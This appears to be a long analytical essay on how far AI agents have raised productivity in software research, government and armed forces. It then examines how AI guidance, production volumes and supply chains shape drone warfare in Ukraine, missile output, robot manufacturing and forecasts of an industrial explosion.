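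Progress in the models is the closest thing to a final result. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each day of a researcher's work. OpenAI calculates that its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the industry since late 2024. An 11-fold increase in agents' work coincided with progress perhaps 17 per cent faster than the industry trend.

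That comparison can't isolate the effect of agents, because the two figures cover different periods and models, and OpenAI also had more compute. If improvements get harder to find, progress might have slowed without the agents, in which case they contributed more than the 17 per cent. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that research sped up in proportion to the work agents did.

Choosing what to work on is one likely reason. High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI in August. In the November interviews, researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas. People also spend time on testing. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*,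 seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

Cost also limits what organisations gain from AI. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible, and then introduced spending caps. When a company rewards token use, staff will use more tokens, whether or not the work is worth the price.

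### Where the gains came quickly

The developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used AI agents to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, one of the fastest large conversions so far. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025.

A port avoids most of the usual bottlenecks. The old program already defines what to build, agents can check much of their work by running the same tests on both versions, and the program already has users. The 11 days don't include any time developers later spend fixing faults the tests missed. Similar jobs, such as moving a bank's software off an obsolete system, could also bring quick gains if the old system has thorough tests, but many don't.

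Technical support inside OpenAI also changed quickly. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers know at once whether an AI's advice worked, and they don't need a colleague's approval to try it. In He and colleagues' company, managers had the largest percentage gain, with their output of pull requests rising by about 86 per cent. Most of them had probably written little code before, so the rise was from a low starting point.

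### Governments and armed forces

Governments have published more about access to AI than about its results. When the US Department of Defense launched its GenAI.mil service in December 2025, it announced that about 3 million military staff, civilians and contractors would have access to it. That figure counts potential users and does not measure whether they plan operations or process paperwork any faster.

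In a trial in late 2024, the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a working day. But a separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had made the department more productive. Users may overestimate the time they save, and 26 minutes spread over a day is hard to turn into finished work.

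He and colleagues also cite a public-sector study of the version of Copilot for programmers, which found no significant change in productivity. All of these tests involved tools much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so they are better evidence of how public bodies handle new tools than of what those bodies could now gain. For armed forces, an audit that timed the same staff work with and without AI and checked its quality would provide useful evidence that a count of user accounts can't.

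### A slow start or a lasting limit

Small early gains from AI may be followed by larger ones. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use the term productivity J-curve for the way a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Companies have to redesign procedures and retrain staff before they benefit. Official statistics count the hours spent on this work but mostly miss the value of what the work creates, such as a better way of handling claims.

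Let u be the share of employees busy with reorganisation and a the output of each of the others, with output before AI set to 1. Measured output per employee is

(1 − u) × a

Suppose 15 per cent of a company's staff work on reorganisation for two years and then return to their normal jobs. The table compares a company that eventually gains from its new procedures with one where another step, such as human review, limits the gain.

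| Year | Output per employee if the gains come late | Output per employee if a limit remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 (a = 1.05) | 0.89 (a = 1.05) |
| 2 | 0.98 (a = 1.15) | 0.94 (a = 1.10) |
| 3 | 1.30 (a = 1.30) | 1.10 (a = 1.10) |

These companies were indistinguishable in the first year, and the difference in the second year is small enough that something else could have caused it.

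The history of computers supports the view that gains from AI will grow as organisations learn to use it. He and colleagues compare their results with the IT investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which paid off only after a delay and alongside new skills and ways of working. They found that the gain from AI was 1.51 times after three months of use, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine, under a less cautious method than their main estimate. But three new models came out during the study, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because their test found as large an effect for an invented release date as for the real ones. Output also rose from the start instead of dipping first, although pull requests don't measure time that engineers took from other duties.

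A better test would follow organisations that keep the same model for a year or two. If their gains keep growing, they are still learning how to use it. Researchers could also compare companies that redesigned their review and testing with companies that only bought the tools. If there is a J-curve, the first group should gain more, and growth in releases and customers should eventually match growth in code. If experienced users still write far more code but release little more than everyone else, the limit is probably lasting.

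Demirer and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30 per cent, so better tools do help organisations finish more work. But the 30 per cent increase came with 17 times as much code, which suggests that the steps after coding limit releases only slightly less than before.

Better models could remove some of these limits without any reorganisation. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, which would include choosing what to try next. One OpenAI researcher thought he was still better than the models at picking ideas, but was not at all confident that this would last. Better models would not remove the limit of weak demand, because an app's users have only so much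 time.

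## Drones, robots and weapons that must still be built

Software companies using AI ran short of reviewers and customers. Armed forces and factories face a harder limit, because somebody has to build every drone, robot and missile. A country can load new guidance software onto all its drones in a day, but each drone also needs an airframe, motors, a battery, a camera, an onboard chip and usually an explosive charge. Better software doesn't make these parts cheaper. In the notation used for tanks, the software adds to the fixed cost F(q) and the parts add to the marginal cost m(q).

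### A guidance module the size of a bar of soap

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides rely on FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into a target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, describes how companies add AI to these drones. They sell a module, smaller than a bar of soap, that holds a chip, software and sometimes a camera. One company, The Fourth Law, charges about $50 to $100 for its module.

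The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and flips a switch, and software steers it the rest of the way. This helps because many Russian jammers protect only a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a vehicle or gun. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away no longer needs its radio link when it enters the circle.

Software updates cost almost nothing to distribute. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphone stations to listen for incoming drones and missiles. When a new type of drone appears, the team takes about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates all the stations remotely. But each additional station still costs about $500, and fitting software to new hardware also takes work. The maker of the ZIR targeting kit needs several weeks to a month to adapt it to each new drone design.

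Software can also reduce the time needed to train drone crews. Learning to fly an FPV drone used to take many hours, but CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

### How good a model a drone can carry

A drone's onboard chip has to be cheap, light and energy-efficient, which rules out large models. The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is one of the most advanced examples. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), it carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin module and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a small neural network that detects objects in images. The largest standard version of YOLOv5 has about 87 million parameters, while Kimi K2.6 has a trillion.

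A drone also has to keep up with its camera. If it examines every frame and reads all its weights each time, the largest model it can use is

memory speed / frames per second

The better Jetson Orin modules that fit the V2U can read about 102 gigabytes a second from memory. At 30 frames a second, that is at most 3.4 gigabytes of weights per frame. Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights would not fit in the module's 16 gigabytes of memory. Even if they did, reading them all once would take about five seconds, during which a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour would travel 109 metres.

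A drone could instead send its pictures to a large model in a data centre, but then it would depend on a radio link again. According to CSIS, FPV pilots already deal with signal delays of two to three seconds as well as jamming. Ukrainian forces found modems in the V2U drones they intercepted in the summer of 2025 but none in those from that autumn, so the later drones had no control signal to jam.

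Weapon guidance doesn't need the best AI models, which helps countries that lack them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists steering without satellite navigation, recognising images and locking on to targets among the tasks that small models can learn without much processing power or memory. Bondar says Russia has largely stayed out of the race for the most capable models and adapts open-weight ones, such as Llama and Qwen, for other military and government work. Even so, Russia has probably fielded a drone that chooses its own targets.

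A better large model can help indirectly, by writing guidance software, labelling training images or planning attacks. But a seven-month lead in the best models won't give a country the same lead in what its drones can do on board.

### Why better guidance can add at most five times the hits

Let N be the number of drones and h the share that hit their targets. The expected number of hits is N × h.

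| Drones | Hit rate | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 300 | 20% | 60 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 200 | 100% | 200 |

Software that raises a drone's hit rate from 20 to 60 per cent produces as many hits as tripling production. Each drone can hit only once, so software can multiply hits by at most 1/h, where h is the starting hit rate, or five times for a drone that starts at 20 per cent. Once every drone hits, a country that wants more hits has to build more drones. The limit is ten times for a weapon that starts at 10 per cent but only 1.25 times for one that starts at 80 per cent, so better software can help inaccurate weapons far more than accurate ones.

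Every guided drone needs its own guidance module, which adds to its cost. If a plain drone costs $500 and the module $100, a budget of $50,000 buys 100 plain drones or 83 guided ones. The 83 guided drones score 50 hits, fewer than the 60 that 100 would score but still 2.5 times the plain drones' 20.

In practice, even perfect guidance can't raise the hit rate to 100 per cent. If 30 of every 100 drones fail because the battery is faulty, the weather is bad or there is no target, perfect guidance gives 70 hits, 3.5 times the original 20. A hit may also do too little damage. CSIS notes that the guided drones can usually hit a tank but can't reliably hit its weakest point, so they may disable it without destroying it.

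### Hit rates reported from Ukraine

| Weapon | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|
| Most small FPV drones | 10–15% |
| FPV drones with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |
| Long-range drones against well-defended sites | about 7–10% |

The first four rows are from CSIS. The improvement in the third and fourth rows is larger than in the example above and would mean that one or two drones could do a job that used to take eight or nine. But these are estimates from interviews. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, though companies that sell guidance modules have an interest in reporting high numbers. Nobody has published a trial that sent both kinds of drone against similar targets. Units may also save guided drones for clear views of large vehicles, which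 are easier to hit.

CSIS concludes that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but the ranges it gives for success rates imply 3.5 to 8 times. If skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, autonomous navigation would make their strikes at most 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

Sources disagree about whether AI drones can hit moving targets. CSIS describes a widely used system that can strike vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says that Ukraine's AI drones cannot yet hit moving trucks. A demonstration on one road could easily give a different impression from a season of combat. AI guidance does seem to help, because a drone that no longer needs its radio link avoids a common cause of failure. The 70 to 80 per cent figure is best read as the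 result in good conditions.

Ukraine bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of its production. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, and predicts a twelvefold increase in killing power. If half of the drones become three to four times as likely to hit, the same number of drones would hit only 2 to 2.5 times as often. The rest of the increase would have to come from building more drones.

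The last row of the table is about a different problem, drones that never reach their target. According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, Ukrainian officers told researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, that about 10 drones typically arrive when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 at a well-defended site. At $20,000 to $80,000 a drone, Ukraine spends $200,000 to $1.2 million for each one that arrives. Air defences presumably stop most of the others before better aim in the final kilometre could help.

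### How many drones each country builds

| Country | Drones a year | Period | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | about 2 million | 2024 | Ukraine's defence minister |
| Ukraine | about 4 million | 2025 | Independent analysts |
| Ukraine | 5 to 6 million | 2026, forecast | Independent analysts |
| Ukraine | 10 million | July 2026, annual rate | President Zelensky |
| Russia | 1.2 to 1.8 million | Reported in June 2026 | Ukrainian intelligence |
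| China | about 2 million, mostly civilian | Reported in June 2026 | Usual estimate |
| United States | about 50,000 | Late 2025, army purchases only | US Army |

TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* gives the analysts' figures and those for Russia and China. The figure for Russia may be unreliable because it is an estimate by one of Russia's enemies.

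Ukraine's own figures for drone production vary by a factor of two. Zelensky said in July that the country produces 10 million drones a year and will produce 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A soldier and former member of parliament expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone this year (UA.News, 2026, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*). Some of the gap may come from counting what factories could make if somebody paid for it. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said the 20 million depends on allied money.

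Orders have certainly grown. In October 2026, the defence ministry said that its procurement agency's drone orders were running at 5.5 times the previous year's level and its deliveries at almost 3.7 times. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) presents this as a rise in production, but deliveries to one agency can also grow because it buys a larger share of what factories make. (An increase to 3.7 times is also a rise of 270 per cent.)

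Battlefield use gives a rough check on the production figures. The National's *West poorly equipped for future drone wars* (2025) reports that Ukraine used about 9,000 drones on an average day, or 3.3 million a year, which fits the analysts' figure of 4 million for 2025. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* reports that a Ukrainian minister claimed in July 2026 that drones had hit more than 800,000 verified targets since January. At 5.5 million drones a year, Ukraine would have built about 3 million by then, which works out to 27 targets hit for every 100 drones built. At 10 million a year, it would be 15 targets per 100 drones.

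Both results are far below 70 to 80 per cent, but they are crude because some drones only observe, some drop bombs and return, and others were still in storage. Nobody outside the Ukrainian government has confirmed the target count. Still, if most drones hit their targets, the claimed count would probably be in the millions.

Ukraine's drone production has grown remarkably since the full-scale war began, whichever of these figures one uses. The Australian Army Research Centre says that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. It calls this an increase of 900 per cent, but it is 900-fold. The 4.5 million may overstate actual output, since RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* gives the same number as the target for 2025.

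### American programmes so far

The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in August 2023 and promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly received hundreds. Through the newer Drone Dominance programme, which has a budget of about $1.1 billion, the Pentagon plans to buy more than 300,000 small attack drones by 2027, starting with 30,000. The army's leaders have talked about buying a million drones within two to three years.

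Actual orders have been small by Ukrainian standards. UA.News reports that under Drone Dominance the Pentagon ordered an additional 1,320 attack drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones. At the rate The National gives, Ukraine would use these up in three and a half hours. Britain had received 6,000 FPV drones in 2025 by November, enough to last Ukraine 16 hours at the same rate.

The US Marine Corps chose two munitions that cost much more than ordinary FPV drones. Small Wars Journal (2026) points to where the Marines expect to fight and how they would supply and maintain the weapons. Like the designers of the Sherman tank, a unit that has to ship everything across an ocean must plan around transport, and it can reasonably pay more for each drone if it then needs to ship fewer.

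Buyers may have to wait for drones to be built. CSIS reports that Ukraine ordered more than 200 V-BAT reconnaissance drones from the American company Shield AI, which could then make only 120 a year.

### Motors and batteries from China, chips from America

A count of finished drones understates China's importance, because other countries build theirs from Chinese parts. The V2U, for example, has Chinese motors and batteries. China makes about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which small electric motors need to be light and powerful. It also makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. CSIS says China has banned sales of key drone and electronic components to Ukraine. RUSI (2025) considers NATO countries highly unlikely to match the current scale of cooperation between China and Russia on small drones.

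The chips tell a different story. Bondar analysed 705 parts relevant to AI that Ukrainians had recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems.

| Type of part | Share from companies based in the United States |
|---|---|
| Memory | 69% |
| Processors | 57% |
| Sensors | 38% |

Chinese companies supplied less than 9 per cent of all the parts, but a company's factories may be in a different country from its headquarters. The parts are mostly ordinary commercial electronics, which middlemen can buy and resell, so sanctions have not stopped them from reaching Russia.

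Each side therefore depends on parts it does not control. If China stopped selling motors to a country that builds a million drones a year, that country's guidance software would be of little use until someone built a motor factory. Russia has tried to plan for its own supply, with a target of 130,000 large drones a year by 2030, but this target is weak evidence of future output. Bondar cites the Russian company Kronshtadt, which in 2021 presented a combat drone that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. The aircraft was still in development in 2024, and Bondar found no sign that Russia had used such a swarm in battle. Cheap designs by volunteers, such as the Molniya, reached mass production sooner because the state paid for them only after they had worked at the front.

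### Missiles and interceptors

Missile production expands much more slowly than drone production. Patriot batteries fire PAC-3 MSE interceptors at ballistic missiles and aircraft. Lockheed Martin delivered 500 of these interceptors in 2024 and 620 in 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed with the Pentagon to raise output to about 2,000 a year over seven years. Each one needs a radar seeker and a solid-fuel rocket motor, which only a few specialised suppliers make and test. A workshop, by contrast, can assemble an FPV drone from parts that hobbyists also buy.

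If a battery fires two interceptors at each target, the entire output of 2025 would be enough for 310 targets. If an interceptor already hits 80 per cent of the time, perfect guidance software would raise the number of hits by only a quarter.

Attackers can exploit the shortage by sending cheap drones. The Hoover Institution essay on quality and mass describes an American destroyer firing a $2 million interceptor at a $50,000 drone, a ratio of 40 to one. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran’s Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* reports that the Royal Navy fired Aster 15 missiles worth £1 million each at cheap drones in the Red Sea. Firing such an expensive interceptor can still be a sound decision, since the American destroyer it protects costs $3 billion. The bigger problem is that a navy may run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones.

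Cheaper interceptors are the obvious answer. In December 2023, the United States announced plans to buy nearly 7,000 Coyotes, which are small anti-drone interceptors, through 2029. That is a little over 1,000 a year, and in 2024 it confirmed an order for 600. Ukraine now builds fast interceptor drones, so defenders can also benefit from cheap airframes with good software.

### Precise mass and its critics

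Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military innovation stresses money and organisational change, thinks cheap, accurate weapons have changed the old choice between quality and quantity. In an article for War on the Rocks, he and Joshua Schwartz argue that technology has eroded the division between scale and sophistication. In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he calls the result "precise mass" and cites the fighting in Ukraine, in the Red Sea and between Israel and Iran.

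For most of the past fifty years, accuracy required an expensive missile, so in the wartime formula a higher q meant a much higher c(q) and a smaller N. A $100 module now makes a drone far more accurate while adding perhaps a fifth to its price, so an army can have both accuracy and large numbers. Even weak groups can do this. The Houthis in Yemen, for example, attacked shipping with Iranian drones and with versions they built themselves. A separate Hoover Institution essay adds that cheap precise weapons let an army apply mass across a wide area, whereas commanders used to have to concentrate their soldiers at one decisive point.

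The strongest critics, at RUSI, point out that Ukraine was still taking heavy casualties and slowly losing ground despite being a world leader in drones. They also think that by relying on drones, NATO would be choosing the kind of war Russia has prepared for. Unmanned Airspace quotes their judgement that Russia has the most formidable counter-drone defences in the world, with jammers, netting, extra armour and infantry who train to shoot drones down. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that drones do not replace high-end weapons but are increasingly necessary to get those weapons through to their targets.

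Some soldiers share these doubts. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) draws on six months with an FPV team in the Donbas. According to Jalopnik's summary in *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*, Jajcay argues that the drones are very fragile and may end up mattering less than traditional weapons such as artillery.

The argument from Ukraine's losses is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how much ground Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, would have lost without drones. The soldier quoted by UA.News says Russian assault groups have shrunk from dozens of men to a few because drones monitor the whole front. That suggests drones can inflict heavy losses on attackers even when they don't win the war. Plichta, who studied Ukraine's long-range attacks from June 2022 to January 2025, found that one-way drones imposed severe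 costs on Russia even though air defences could shoot them down.

The point about defences is stronger, because a hit rate of 60 per cent lasts only until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and nets and decoys can bring it back down to 20 per cent. A developer can then send a software update to every drone at once, while the enemy has to fit nets to one vehicle at a time. But no update will let a small explosive charge penetrate thicker armour. Bronk's combination of cheap drones and a smaller number of powerful weapons therefore seems more sensible than relying on either alone, and it is compatible with most of what Horowitz says.

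### Robots delivered and robots promised

Robots are limited in the same way as drones. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, including 295,000 in China and 34,000 in the United States. Most of these are fixed arms that weld, lift or assemble. Better software can increase their output only until the arms' speed or the supply of parts limits it.

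Humanoid robots could use tools and buildings made for people, but few exist. The research company Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, mostly from China. Even if they all worked without a break, they would supply only as many hours as 55,000 full-time employees. Many went to laboratories, exhibitions and companies that were testing them, so a robot that has been shipped isn't necessarily doing useful work.

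Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, said in March 2025 that the company hoped to build about 5,000 of its Optimus robots that year, and it has since announced a production line for a million a year. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped only about 150 in 2025.

Li and Bye's low estimate was that 33 million agents would be running the most capable models at the end of 2027, or about 2,500 for every humanoid robot that manufacturers shipped in 2025. For some time, a country with the best models may have plenty of advice on how to build things but very few machines to carry it out.

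### The industrial explosion

AI could loosen this limit by speeding up the factories themselves. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People who follow an AI's instructions | Ten times the output within a few years |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots that build more robots and factories | Doubling about once a year |
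| Atomically precise manufacturing | Tiny machines that assemble materials | Doubling perhaps once a week |

In the first stage, an AI could watch a worker through a camera and explain each step, so that someone with no training could do a skilled job. It could also redesign products and schedule machines. In the second stage, robots make the parts for more robots, which removes the shortage of workers and lets the number of robots grow exponentially. Ten doublings multiply output by about a thousand, which takes ten years at one doubling a year but ten weeks at one a week.

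AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a similar speed for the second stage by another method. It uses the American government's tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow, and finds that physical output would double roughly every year instead of every few decades. The tables record what industries need to produce goods today, but they are less informative about how long it takes to open a mine or whether local residents will allow it.

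Ukraine's drone industry expanded 900-fold in about three years with ordinary workers, which is an encouraging precedent for fast growth. But it mostly assembled parts that existing factories, many of them Chinese, already made in large numbers. A world economy that tried to grow tenfold would have no outside supplier of motors and chips, so every earlier stage of production would have to grow too.

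Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, lists some of these steps for AI's own hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and construct huge buildings and power stations. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers. Under the weak-link model, the slowest of these steps would hold back the rest.

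Permits and construction cause a different kind of problem, which is delay. Suppose robot factories would double every year if each new one could start work immediately, but each has to wait D years for permits and building. Growth is then exponential at a rate g that satisfies

g × e^(g × D) = 0.693

where 0.693 is the growth rate that gives one doubling a year. The table shows the results.

| Delay before a new factory starts work | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
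|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 10 years |
| 16 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

Delays slow the process a lot but don't stop it. The last row is roughly the average time large mines have taken from discovery to first production, though much of that time is spent on exploration and permits, which a government in a hurry could shorten. A true shortage is worse than a delay. If robots need a metal whose supply can grow only 5 per cent a year, and nobody finds a substitute, the number of robots will eventually double only every 14 years.

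Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. She notes that AI companies could buy or build the slower parts of their supply chain. She thinks AI systems that can maintain and reproduce themselves without people could exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Her point about the industry's eagerness to adopt AI is convincing for data centres and chip design, but less so for mines and power lines, where the people who grant permission don't work for AI companies and may gain nothing from granting it.

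The tenfold gain in the first stage also looks optimistic. Better instructions can get more out of the same workers and machines, but ten times as many drones need about ten times as many motors and batteries, unless the AI finds designs that use fewer of them. The yearly doubling in the second stage depends on robots that can do almost any physical job, which the humanoids of 2025 could not.

In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage at this point, and whether a country could lose the race to build the best AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. That outcome is plausible. If two countries began with the same number of robots and doubled them every year, the one that started seven months earlier would have 50 per cent more. But China installed 8.6 times as many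 industrial robots as the United States in 2024. At one doubling a year, a country that far behind would need a head start of about three years to draw level.
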